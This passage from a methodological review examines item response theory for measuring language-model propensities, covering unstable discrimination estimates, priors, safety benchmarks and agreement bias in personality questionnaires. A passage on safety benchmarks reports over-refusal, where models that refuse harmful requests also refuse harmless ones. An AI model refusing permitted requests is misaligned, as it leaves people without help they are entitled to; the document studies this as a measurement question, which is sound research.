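If the two curves are simply multiplied, with a = 1 and a band from −1 to 1, a respondent at the centre succeeds only 53 per cent of the time. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore make the curve steeper for narrow bands and rescale it so that its peak is exactly 1. In this example, the probability at each edge is then 0.57, close to the intended 0.5. But a respondent at the centre can then never fail, so one failure rules out that exact position. This is a strong assumption for systems that sample their answers.

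They also obtain the item parameters in an unusual way, by having GPT-4.1 read each item alongside a written rubric and assign the band on a scale from −3 to 3. They then estimate θ separately for every model and prompt. A model's position therefore doesn't depend on which other models are in the table, and 0 is the rubric's neutral level rather than a group average. However, the estimates depend on the rubric and on how GPT-4.1 interprets it, and the method does not estimate discrimination from the answers.

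The study covered preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, with about 350 items for each. Twelve models answered without a system prompt and under seven prompts that asked for levels from −3 to 3. The prompts spelled out decision rules, such as taking the safer option unless the risky one has a massive advantage. The requested and estimated levels correlated at 0.90 or more in 37 of the 48 model-propensity pairs, but in only four of the 12 for introversion, where the correlation for Nemotron was 0.12. As with personas, a high correlation shows that the model follows the prompt and that the scale detects the difference.

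The estimates for models without a system prompt are less convincing. For risk aversion, the pseudo-R², which measures how much the fitted curve improves on a simple baseline, was 0.12 or lower for 11 of the 12 models. GPT-4o and o1 both had an estimate of −1.34, which would make them fairly risk-seeking, but both also had a pseudo-R² of −0.03, so the curve fitted their answers no better than the baseline. The matching estimates are therefore more likely to come from an estimation problem than from a shared attitude to risk.

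Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help to predict success on other tasks. They measured prediction by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the text, adding the bands for answering beyond one's knowledge raised the average AUROC by a little under 0.02; the starting values were between 0.67 and 0.69. On six existing benchmarks, adding bands for three propensities raised it by 0.019 when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark and by a negligible 0.0015 when it had. These predictors used the bands of the questions, not the models' estimated positions, so the results are better evidence for the rubrics than for θ.

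*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to values but reports no results for any model. It contains 8,376 forced-choice items for 28 propensities, including the ten values in Schwartz's original circle. When GPT-5.1 assigned a band to each item without seeing the intended one, both limits matched in 30.5 per cent of cases and were within one level in 83.2 per cent. Every intended band reaches one end of the scale, so the chance of success only rises or only falls with θ, and the items don't need the two-sided curve. The less biased option is scored as correct. Expected value can justify this for risk aversion, but for a value such as benevolence or tradition, someone has to decide how much of it is too much.

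## How stable are estimates of item discrimination?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had a language model assign the item parameters from a rubric, but most researchers estimate them from the answers. With only a few dozen language models as respondents, discrimination is the hardest parameter to estimate. *HBMIRT*, a paper on IRT software for small samples, puts the recommended sample for a one-dimensional 2PL at more than 500 respondents. Studies of language models use far fewer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), for example, used a 2PL with 24 models in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*.

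### How large is the error?

If we knew every model's θ, estimating a would mean fitting an S-shaped curve to yes/no answers plotted against θ. For an item in the middle of the models' positions, the standard error is roughly

SE(a) = 1 / √(Σ P(1 − P)(θ − b)²)

where the sum runs over the models. A model at the item's difficulty adds nothing to the sum, because it says yes half the time whatever the slope. A model far from the difficulty adds little, because its answer is almost certain. When a = 1.5, the most informative models lie about 1.6 units to either side.

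If the models' positions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each model adds an average of 0.093 to the information about an item's discrimination. The standard error is then 0.66 with 25 models, 0.46 with 50 and 0.33 with 100. With 50 models, a 95 per cent interval around an estimate of 1.5 runs from 0.6 to 2.4. An item's maximum information about a model's position is proportional to a², so it could be anywhere from 0.09 to 1.45. For an item with a difficulty of 2, the standard error with 50 models rises to 0.67 because few models have positions above 2.

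Running the same models again doesn't increase the number of models, but a more precise answer from each model improves the item estimates. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, adding models that report the probability of an answer improved these estimates more efficiently than adding models that give only right or wrong answers.

The formula makes the estimates look more stable than they are, because researchers have to estimate θ as well. In *Estimability before accuracy*, Özdemir (2026) simulated students who answered 20 items with true discriminations between 1 and 2. The table shows his results for complete data.

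| Respondents | Fits that gave a usable solution | Largest a in a fit, on average | Typical error in a | Correlation of estimated and true θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42–46% | 5.77 | 1.29 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 95–99% | 3.45 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 99–100% | 2.64 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

The last three columns cover only the fits that worked. With 40 respondents, the typical error in a was almost as large as a itself, yet the estimates of θ were nearly as good as with 200. A study with few models may therefore rank the models quite well and still be wrong about which items discriminate best. Unlike the simulated students, language models are not independent of one another.

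### Perfect splits and unanimous answers

Suppose six models have positions of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The three below zero answer no to a statement and the three above zero answer yes. With b = 0, the probability of these six answers is 0.14 if a = 1, 0.38 if a = 2, 0.84 if a = 5 and 0.99 if a = 10. This probability keeps rising towards 1 as a increases and the curve approaches a vertical step, so the maximum likelihood estimate of a is infinite, a problem statisticians call separation.

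With so few models, changing two answers can turn an apparently perfect item into an ordinary one. If the two models nearest the centre swap answers, the discrimination estimate drops from infinity to about 1.5.

When a discrimination estimate goes to infinity, software usually stops at some large number. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, limited discrimination to between 1/15 and 15. In a preliminary fit with one discrimination for each of 32 groups of items, two groups had estimates of exactly 15.0, which reflect the limit rather than how well the items discriminate. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) reports a more general failure, in which an ordinary IRT fit to 50 models gave unusable estimates of both a and b.

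If all models answer an item alike, their answers fit any discrimination, as GPT-4 Turbo's constant ratings did in the last section, so researchers normally drop the item. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 of 20,986 items (8 per cent), many of them safety items, because every generative model in their sample of 114 gave the same answer. Models may well also answer value statements such as "Lying for personal gain is wrong" alike.

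Nearly unanimous items cause a problem that is easier to miss, because they stay in the analysis. If 49 of 50 models agree with a statement, the θ of the one model that disagrees determines the estimate of the item's discrimination, a. If that model has the lowest θ, the item separates the models perfectly and the estimate goes to infinity. If its θ is in the middle, the estimate is close to zero.

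### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of these problems on questions about behaviour, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They gave 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks to 192 language models and collected one response per model and item at a temperature of zero. Each benchmark's prescribed judge, such as a classifier or another language model, scored the responses. A score of 1 usually means that the model refused a harmful request, but on OR-Bench-Hard it means that the model answered a harmless request that looks harmful, and on TruthfulQA it means that the model gave a truthful answer.

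The researchers dropped items without variation and responses without a valid score, which left 5,067 items. They fitted a separate 2PL model to each benchmark. The estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

Two other criteria, AIC and BIC, gave conflicting results. Both weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters, but BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the published differences imply that separate discriminations improved the fit by about 1,200 points. AIC adds a penalty of 2 points for each of the nearly 300 extra parameters, or about 600 in total, so it favours the 2PL. Under BIC the penalty is about 5 points each, and the total of about 1,500 exceeds the improvement in fit, so BIC favours the 1PL. The same conflict arose on seven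 of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute BIC's result to its penalty and cite the tenfold variation as evidence against equal discrimination.

But part of that variation is noise. If 300 items all had a true discrimination of 1.5, estimates from 170 independent models would have a standard error of about 0.25, and the highest estimate would be almost three times the lowest. If the models were so closely related that they counted as only 60 independent ones, the ratio would be about nine. Likelihood-ratio tests rely on having many respondents per parameter, but here the parameters outnumber the models. Checking whether the same items discriminate well among other models is more informative.

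### Why the best items get worse

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly divided the models into two halves and fitted a 2PL to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and looked up the same items in the second. Over ten such splits, the items kept on average only 28 per cent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38 per cent on HarmBench, both sets of harmful requests. With priors on the item parameters, the items kept 68 and 76 per cent.

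Selection alone can cause losses this large. An estimate can be high because the item discriminates well, because the error happened to be positive, or both. Items chosen for their high estimates therefore tend to have large positive errors, which don't recur in the other half.

To see how large the effect can be, take 500 invented items with a median discrimination of 1. On a logarithmic scale, let the true values have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the errors in each half one of 0.6. The table follows the 25 items with the highest estimates in the first half, whose true discrimination averages about 1.6. (All averages are geometric means.)

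| | Estimate in first half | Estimate in second half | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a prior | 4.4 | 1.6 | 36% |
| With a log-normal prior | 1.6 | 1.15 | 73% |

A log-normal prior treats log a as a draw from a normal distribution. This makes very large values of a improbable in advance, so an item gets a very large estimate only when the answers strongly support it. In the example, the prior has the same centre and spread as the true values, and it pulls each estimate about 70 per cent of the way to the median on the log scale. This removes the exaggeration from the first half.

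A prior also gives a finite estimate when an item separates the models perfectly. For the six models above, a prior with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for log a gives an estimate of 1.4, and raising the standard deviation to 1 gives 2.8. As with empty grades, the estimate depends heavily on the prior when the data contain little information. A log-normal prior also rules out negative values, so an item that discriminates in the wrong direction will appear to discriminate only weakly.

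The rise in the share kept does not show that the prior improved the choice of items. In the invented example the share doubles, although the prior shrinks all items equally and the same 25 items come out on top. A prior so strong that every item got the same discrimination would bring the share to 100 per cent. The prior improves the choice when some estimates are noisier than others, because it shrinks the noisier ones most and so changes which items rank highest. Showing this improvement would require comparing the selected items with the average item in the second half, or correlating the two halves' rankings.

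Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted 2PL models to the answers of 102 language models to 250 mathematics questions, separately for each of 11 languages. When they split the language models into random halves of 51, the two halves' rankings of items by discrimination correlated at 0.61 on average. That is high enough to identify groups of better and worse items, but too low to trust the exact order. Across languages, the mean correlation was only about 0.10, so how well a question discriminates seems to depend on its wording in each language.

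Estimates of discrimination also depend on the fitting method. When Dhar and colleagues fitted the same answers with two methods, the two sets of 2PL discriminations correlated at only 0.13, because one method pushed its estimates towards zero. The two sets of 1PL difficulties correlated at 0.93.

### Discrimination on which scale?

An item discriminates between models along a particular latent dimension, and the safety benchmarks have more than one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the estimated positions of the 134 models with scores on all eight benchmarks. Three factors explained 77 per cent of the variance, while a single factor explained 47 per cent.

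| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm (0.65). Some criteria supported only two factors, so the researchers are confident only that there are at least two.

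A single 2PL fitted to all eight benchmarks would probably measure mainly refusal. In the researchers' one-dimensional fit to all the items, the average loading was 0.92 for HarmBench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. A truthfulness item might get a discrimination near zero on that scale, even if it separated truthful models from untruthful ones well. The same could happen to a statement about loyalty in a questionnaire that is mostly about honesty.

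Like value items, refusal items have no natural answer key. More refusal is not always better, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. However, a refusal is something the model does, while a rating of a value statement is only a statement about what is right or what the model is like. Developers also train refusal directly, which may spread models out more widely on refusal than on values. A tenfold range of discriminations on safety benchmarks therefore doesn't mean that value items vary as much. The human aggression items that Bürkner analysed hardly varied in discrimination.

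Estimates of discrimination also depend on how responses are scored. HarmBench was the only benchmark where adding a minimum probability of success to the curve improved AIC, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that a lenient judge may be the reason. A judge that passes some harmful answers flattens an item's curve, so an item with a clear request can look poor because its judge is unreliable.

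Setting the temperature to zero raises discrimination estimates. A model with a 0.68 chance of saying yes when sampled will always say yes at a temperature of zero, apart from technical variation. If a 2PL described the sampled answers perfectly, the zero-temperature answers would separate the models perfectly on every item, and every discrimination would be infinite. The estimates are finite because models' answers depart from the 2PL curve, for example when a model reacts peculiarly to a particular item. Discriminations from zero-temperature answers are therefore not comparable with those from sampled answers.

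### What happens when the set of models changes?

Adding extreme models can change every discrimination. Suppose 40 models have positions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher adds ten early models, all at −3. The standard deviation rises to 1.5. When the software rescales it to 1, every discrimination becomes 1.5 times as large, although none of the curves has changed.

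Adding models can also change how the items rank. If the 40 original models all accept a statement and the ten early ones all reject it, a statement that did not distinguish between the original models now separates the two groups perfectly. In Wachter and colleagues' study, the left and right versions of the models had a similar influence.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem, because one model's peculiarities enter the estimate several times. Suppose ten models are at θ = −1 and ten are at θ = 1, and five in each group accept a statement. Acceptance is unrelated to θ, so the statement's discrimination is 0. Now add five more versions of one model from the upper group that accepted the statement. If they also accept it, ten of the 15 models in that group do, and the estimated discrimination rises to 0.35. If the duplicated model and its new versions had all rejected the statement,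 the estimate would be −0.35.

Land and Bikel reduced this problem by choosing models whose patterns of correct answers all correlated below 0.8 with one another. They still warn that their 114 models amount to fewer than 114 independent respondents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' list includes 36 models from Alibaba, and it includes GPT-4o mini twice, under its general name and under a dated version name. A random split puts related models like these in both halves, so the two halves agree better than two unrelated groups of models would. Putting all of a developer's models in the same half would be a stricter test.

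Difficulty is less sensitive to such changes. *RIDE* (2025) found that the difficulty ranking of 2,000 mathematics items barely changed when researchers added two or five models to an original 35. But every fit included the original 35 models, so the rankings were likely to correlate highly, and the test did not cover discrimination.

### Should a small study use the 1PL or the 2PL?

The 1PL uses one slope for all items. This is wrong whenever the true slopes differ, but it is stable because an item's answers can't change how much weight that item gets. The 2PL estimates a separate slope for each item, so in a small sample, differences between the estimated slopes may be noise. A 2PL with a shared prior on the slopes is between the two, because it lets the slopes differ but pulls them toward a common value.

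Suppose the true discriminations average 1.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.4. The typical errors in a, based on the approximate standard errors from the start of this section, are as follows.

| Independent models | One slope for all items | Separate slopes | Separate slopes with a prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 192 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

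Separate slopes become more accurate than a single shared slope at about 67 models. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the models are independent and their positions are known. The last column assumes a prior with the right centre and spread. Researchers can estimate both from all the items together in a hierarchical model. *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model* (König, Spoden and Frey, 2022) tests this approach for small samples.

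The choice of weights matters less if the aim is to locate the models. In this example, equal weights would lose about 7 per cent of the information about θ near the items' difficulties, and more if the true slopes differed more widely. Weights estimated without a prior would lose about 15 per cent with 25 models, 8 per cent with 50 and 2 per cent with 192. This fits Özdemir's finding that poor estimates of a did little to worsen estimates of θ.

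The choice between the 1PL and the 2PL matters most for selecting items. Dhar and colleagues fitted each one to data from 80 per cent of the language models, kept the most informative half of the items, and ranked the remaining language models on those items. For general knowledge questions, the median correlation between this ranking and the ranking on all items was 1.00 with the 1PL and 0.83 with the 2PL. For mathematics questions, the figures were 0.97 and 0.95, while random selection gave about 0.96. However, the comparison favours the 1PL because the target ranking was based on plain accuracy, which weights all items equally.

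Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results are more favourable to estimated discriminations. Using priors, they calibrated the items on 75 per cent of the models and built a 25-item test for each of the three factors. Among the remaining models, the test for refusal strictness predicted the full score with an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for randomly chosen items. For contextual harm, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.065 and 0.067. Discrimination estimates from over 100 models can therefore help in choosing items for a short test, though sometimes only slightly.

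Selecting items by information is doubtful when the group of models is much smaller. In *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) studied 29,309 items with only 12 models. Between 21 and 88 per cent of the items appeared to carry almost no information, depending on the position of interest. When he accounted for uncertainty in difficulty, the share never exceeded 9.3 per cent. These results leave out uncertainty in discrimination, which he held fixed because letting both parameters vary produced poorly calibrated predictions. Selecting items by either measure of information was not reliably better than selecting them at random. However, the target ranking came from the same fitted model, which may have made the task too easy to show a difference.

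For a value questionnaire with a few dozen models, a 2PL with a shared prior is the best default. If the answers give little evidence that the slopes differ, the 2PL's results will be close to the 1PL's. A researcher without such a prior should use the 1PL and not rank the items by discrimination.

### Reporting discrimination estimates

Researchers should report an interval with each discrimination estimate, preferably by resampling developers, each with all of its language models, and refitting the item response model to each resample. Resampling individual answers or runs would make the interval too narrow. Researchers should also state the prior or any limits on the discrimination parameter *a* and show how the estimates change under a wider prior, since an estimate that shifts with the prior provides little information about the item.

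A split-half result should include the second-half average for all items as well as for the selected ones. If the best items fall from 4.4 to 1.6 while the average item stays at 1.1, the selected items still discriminate better than average, but if the average item is also at 1.6, their selection reflected only noise. Readers also need the full list of models, with exact versions and developers, to identify near-copies and refit the items without them.

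## Does a discriminating item separate models by value or by habit of answering?

If an item's discrimination stays high across resamples of the models, sampling error is an unlikely explanation, but the item may still measure something other than the intended value. High discrimination means only that answers to the item rise and fall with whatever the other items have in common. If models differ in how readily they agree with statements, that common factor could be the tendency to agree.

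Items can discriminate strongly even when they are meaningless. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020) had people rate statements about whether they could change their "gavagai", a meaningless word. The answers formed two strong factors, one for the statements that gavagai can change and one for the statements that it can't, with typical loadings of about 0.85 to 0.90. A loading of 0.85 corresponds to a 2PL discrimination of about 2.7, which most questionnaire designers would consider good.

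### Two parts of an answer

In June 2026, researchers who had tested 56 language models on personality and attitudes to risk published a way to tell a trait from a habit of answering. They write the answer of respondent i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + β_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the rating scale, and θ_i is the respondent's position on the trait, in the units of that scale. The keying k_j is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The response bias β_i is the respondent's tendency towards one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says, and ε_ij is noise. (The researchers use the letter b for the bias, but b already stands for difficulty.)

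Take a five-point scale, so that m = 3, and a model with θ = 4 on honesty and β = 0.5. Apart from noise, it gives "I admit my mistakes" a 4.5 and "I bend the truth when it suits me" a 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Over many items, the noise averages out and the means of the forward and reverse items are

F_i = θ_i + β_i

R_i = 2m − θ_i + β_i

The trait is m plus half the difference between the two means, which is 3 + (4.5 − 2.5)/2 = 4. The bias is the average of the two means minus m, which is (4.5 + 2.5)/2 − 3 = 0.5.

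The two means also show which part varies more between respondents. Their covariance is

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + β, −θ + β) = σ_β² − σ_θ²

where σ_β² is the variance of the bias and σ_θ² that of the trait. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the covariance is negative. If they differ mainly in the bias, it is positive. When trait and bias are uncorrelated, both means have the variance σ_θ² + σ_β². With ρ for the correlation between F and R, the bias then accounts for

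σ_β² / (σ_θ² + σ_β²) = (1 + ρ)/2

of the systematic variation between respondents.

All this requires the answers as the respondent gave them, before any reverse scoring, and mistakes are easy to make. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, corrects two. The original scoring reversed people's answers to 13 reverse-keyed items but not the models' answers. It also measured agreement bias as the forward mean minus the reverse mean, which in the notation above is 2(θ − m) and contains the trait but no bias. The original audit put GPT-5.4 mini's shift towards agreement at 1.29 on that index. The corrected figure, on a balanced index, is 0.21 standard deviations.

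### What a one-dimensional fit picks up

Under this response model, the answers to two items j and l have covariance k_j k_l σ_θ² + σ_β². The bias moves all answers up or down together, while the trait moves answers to forward and reverse items in opposite directions. These two patterns are independent when the questionnaire has equal numbers of forward and reverse items. The first factor follows the stronger pattern, so it is the bias whenever σ_β² is larger than σ_θ².

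Researchers normally reverse-score the reverse items before fitting an IRT model. The trait then moves all items in the same direction, while the bias moves the forward and reverse items in opposite directions. Suppose one standard deviation of the trait changes the log-odds of a yes by 0.8 on every item, and one standard deviation of the bias changes them by 1.6. The latent variable in a 2PL fitted to the reverse-scored answers will then follow the bias, with discriminations of about 1.4 for the forward items and −1.4 for the reverse ones. In the political scale discussed earlier, a negative discrimination would have suggested a coding mistake, but here the bias produces negative discriminations even though the items are coded correctly.

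Software that allows only positive discriminations can't represent this pattern. It will probably fit one half of the items and estimate discriminations near zero for the other half. If the reverse-keyed items are the ones near zero, a researcher may drop them as poor measures of the trait and so lose the only evidence of the bias.

With forward items alone, every pair of items has the covariance σ_θ² + σ_β². A trait variance of 0.1 and a bias variance of 0.5 give the same covariance, 0.6, as a trait variance of 0.5 and a bias variance of 0.1, so testing more models cannot separate trait from bias. Such a questionnaire will also look reliable. The table shows the average correlation between ten reverse-scored items and the resulting Cronbach's alpha in two invented groups, where each item has a total variance of 1.

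| Group | Trait variance | Bias variance | All forward: correlation, alpha | Half reversed: correlation, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly bias | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60, 0.94 | 0.04, 0.32 |
| Mostly trait | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40, 0.87 | 0.34, 0.84 |

The group that differs mostly in bias has the higher alpha on the forward questionnaire, but its alpha drops by about two thirds when half the items are reversed.

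### Do models differ mostly in bias?

The June 2026 study treated each of its 56 models as one respondent. Ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and the other 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, in a new conversation for every item and at a temperature of zero. The researchers compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered the same questionnaire.

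| | Correlation of forward and reverse means, across five traits | Share of variation due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| 56 language models | +0.61 to +0.81 | 81–90% |
| 20,993 people | −0.69 to −0.82 | 9–16% |

The signs are opposite for every trait. Even the weakest correlation among the models is hard to attribute to chance. If the 56 models were independent, its 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.75, or a bias share of 71 to 88 per cent. The interval would be wider if the models are related, but the trait could account for the larger share only if the interval extended below zero.

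The researchers then added 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk, for which they had data from 1,507 people. This made 29 instruments in all, counting each personality trait as one. In a task, the bias is a preference for one labelled option, and an item's keying depends on whether that option is the risky one. Among models, an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between its items, compared with −0.41 among people. Instruments with no or almost no reverse-keyed items had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. For balanced instruments, the average correlation was about zero, and one task had an alpha of −0.52. These figures closely resemble the upper row of the invented example.

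The relationship held under ten ways of asking the questions, including keeping earlier items in view, reading probabilities directly from the model, and reversing the order of the answer options. Reversing the options on every item only changes the sign of the bias on all items at once, so it doesn't remove the problem. Difficulty with negation doesn't explain the results either, because the personality correlations changed by at most 0.08 when the researchers kept only reverse items without a negation.

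However, the share may be as large as 81 to 90 per cent because the trait differences are small. If developers all train their models to be agreeable and calm, the models will differ little in those traits, and even a moderate bias will account for most of the remaining differences in their answers. The rating scale can increase the share further, because a strong bias pushes some answers past the end of the scale and so hides part of the trait. For example, a model with θ = 4 and β = 2 would give forward items a 6 but is limited to a 5. It gives reverse items a 4, which is scored as a 2, so the estimated trait is 3.5 instead of 4.

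The bias was smaller in more capable models. Averaged over the instruments with both keyings, its size was 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, and it ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across individual models. For the average person it was 0.09. This somewhat understates the bias in individual people, because the researchers averaged the human answers before computing it, so one person's tendency to agree could cancel another's tendency to disagree. They also warn that ten proprietary models are too few for standard statistical tests. It is therefore uncertain whether bias still outweighs traits in comparisons of only the leading models.

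The 56 models lay on both sides of the neutral point, so this is not simply acquiescence, which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) defines, following the survey researcher Jon Krosnick, as endorsing any assertion regardless of its content. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) similarly reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". It also describes an earlier test with 37,975 question variations in which models leaned towards "no" in English. The cause of these leanings remains unknown.

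### Choosing the items chooses the ranking

If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, a respondent's average after reverse scoring is θ + (1 − 2p)β. An example with two invented models shows how this affects a comparison.

| | θ | β | Forward items only | Half and half | Reverse items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Model B | 3.5 | −0.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

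A looks more honest than B on forward items, but B looks much more honest than A on reverse items. A researcher who keeps the items with the highest discriminations may end up with mostly one keying without intending to, since the trait and the bias both affect answers to items of the same keying in the same way.

The researchers found such gaps between forward-only and reverse-only profiles in all 56 models, including the leading ones. The average bias was larger for risk (0.51) than for personality (0.30). They did not test questionnaires about moral or political values, so the size of the bias there is unknown. Many of those questionnaires word most of their items in one direction, so they could not reveal the bias.

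### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues reached a partly different view of what models' answers share. For each of their 45 questionnaires, they scored the 50 models on the first factor or component of the models' own answers, whatever trait the questionnaire was meant to measure. The first component of these scores, which they call the Pinocchio dimension, accounts for 47.1 per cent of the variance, and the second for 12.0 per cent. The Pinocchio dimension correlates more strongly than ±0.50 with 32 of the 45 scores, including those for empathy and the need for closure.

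Models that score high on this component tend to agree that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset. GPT-5.4 Pro scores low, at −10.34, while the ordinary GPT-5.4 scores 1.42, so the component doesn't simply separate developers. Three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, rated what agreement with each of 289 items would imply about a respondent. Items about inner life were more positively associated with the component (a standardized coefficient of 0.23), and socially desirable items more negatively (−0.41). Six such ratings together explained 22.1 per cent of the variation in how strongly items were associated with it.

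In a second test, the prompt asked for the answers a typical human would give, and the variance between models on an item was about 61 per cent lower. Plisiecki and colleagues then scored the models' original answers, giving more weight to the items where disagreement had dropped most, such as those on mental imagery and empathy. This score correlated at 0.864 with the component. Because both were computed from the same answers, the correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, but it fits the idea that models differ in how far they attribute experiences to themselves.

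A habit of agreeing can't explain the whole component. It would make a model agree both that its emotions overwhelm it and that it usually stays calm when things go wrong, yet these two items correlate with the component at 0.82 and −0.65. A preference for high numbers doesn't fit well either. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, whose standard form runs from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, models that scored high on the component gave low numbers on these items because they agreed with the statements.

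So content matters to this dimension, but not the content the questionnaires were designed to measure. An item about empathy could have high discrimination because it separates models that say they have feelings from models that deny it. But Plisiecki and colleagues have no separate term for response bias, and their scoring method would measure the bias in any questionnaire where it is the stronger pattern. Their analysis can't show how much of the 47.1 per cent is bias.

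Repeating the questions doesn't show whether an item separates models by value or by habit. The models usually gave the same answer when an item came up twice, but a model with a stable bias would do the same, and the 56-model study found that biases are stable, at least within one type of instrument. The same objection applies to *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which reports structured, model-specific profiles from repeated runs in Chinese and English.

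*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) provides better evidence that models differ in more than bias. Ten open-weight models rated over 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as arousal and morality, five times each. Kriegmair and Wulff divided each rating into the consensus about the word, the model's general leaning, the model's particular deviation on that word, and noise. The particular deviations made up 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, and the best predictor of a model's deviations on one quality was its own deviations on the others. Some of this may still be a habit of answering. For instance, a model that exaggerates every rating deviates upwards on words that all models rate high and downwards on words they rate low, and Kriegmair and Wulff count these deviations as individuality. For morality, the general leanings were also substantial.

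### Adding a factor for the bias

With both keyings in the questionnaire, one can estimate trait and bias together. For yes/no answers, the 2PL becomes

P(yes) = σ(a_j θ_i + β_i + d_j)

The trait θ has a variance of 1, the bias β has a variance ω, and the two are uncorrelated. The analyst leaves the answers as given, so forward items have a positive discrimination a_j and reverse items a negative one. The bias has a weight of 1 on every item. For graded answers, each step c gets its own d_jc, as in the GRM:

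P(Y ≥ c) = σ(a_j θ_i + β_i + d_jc)

If the analyst has already reverse-scored the reverse items, β needs a minus sign on those items, and d changes accordingly.

For example, let a be 1.5 for a forward item and −1.5 for a reverse item, with d = 0 for both. One model has θ = 1 and no bias (β = 0), and another has θ = 0 and β = 1.5. Both models answer yes to the forward item with probability 0.82. On the reverse item, the first answers yes with probability 0.18 and the second with probability 0.82, and that difference identifies the bias.

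Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, describe the linear version, the random intercept model. It adds a constant ω to every entry of the usual covariance matrix for the trait factors and noise. This is only one extra parameter, so the method is feasible with a few dozen language models. *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, a tutorial from 2026, and *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* both stress that the method needs reverse-keyed items. Without them, and with equal discriminations, the answers determine only the sum a² + ω. If the discriminations differ, software may return separate estimates, but they depend entirely on the assumption that the bias affects all items equally.

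The extra factor doesn't always improve the scores. In Nieto and colleagues' simulations, adding it gave an excellent fit however strong the bias was, but estimated respondents' true positions no better than a model with the trait alone. One of their illustrations suggests a reason. On a balanced ten-item scale scored from 1 to 4, a respondent low on the trait should total 14 and one high on it 36. If each agrees with the five items they should reject, the totals become 24 and 26. Agreement has replaced those answers rather than shifted them, so no later adjustment can recover them. Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A new model for Acquiescence*, therefore treat agreement as a mixture, in which a yes comes either from the trait or from a separate process that doesn't depend on it.

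The extra factor may help more when the bias is larger than the trait, as among the 56 models, because a one-dimensional 2PL would then place the models by their bias. A plain average of a balanced, reverse-scored questionnaire would also avoid this. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* explains that bias on the forward items offsets bias on the reverse items in such an average, although a model of the single items still needs the extra factor. Weighting the items by discrimination can bring back some of the bias. If ten forward items have a discrimination of 1.5 and ten reverse items have a discrimination of 1.0, the weighted average keeps a fifth of the bias. *Measuring single constructs by single items* adds that the offset is never complete in practice, since the two kinds of item may not prompt the same amount of indiscriminate agreement.

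Reverse items are hard to write for some values. "Lying for personal gain is acceptable" reverses "Lying for personal gain is wrong", but the opposite of a statement about loyalty may be a statement about fairness. The researchers who studied 56 models suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items instead of rewriting them, which nobody had yet tested. This could separate the trait from a preference for the first option or the highest number, but not from a tendency to agree with any statement, because a model with that tendency would choose "agree" wherever it appeared on the scale.

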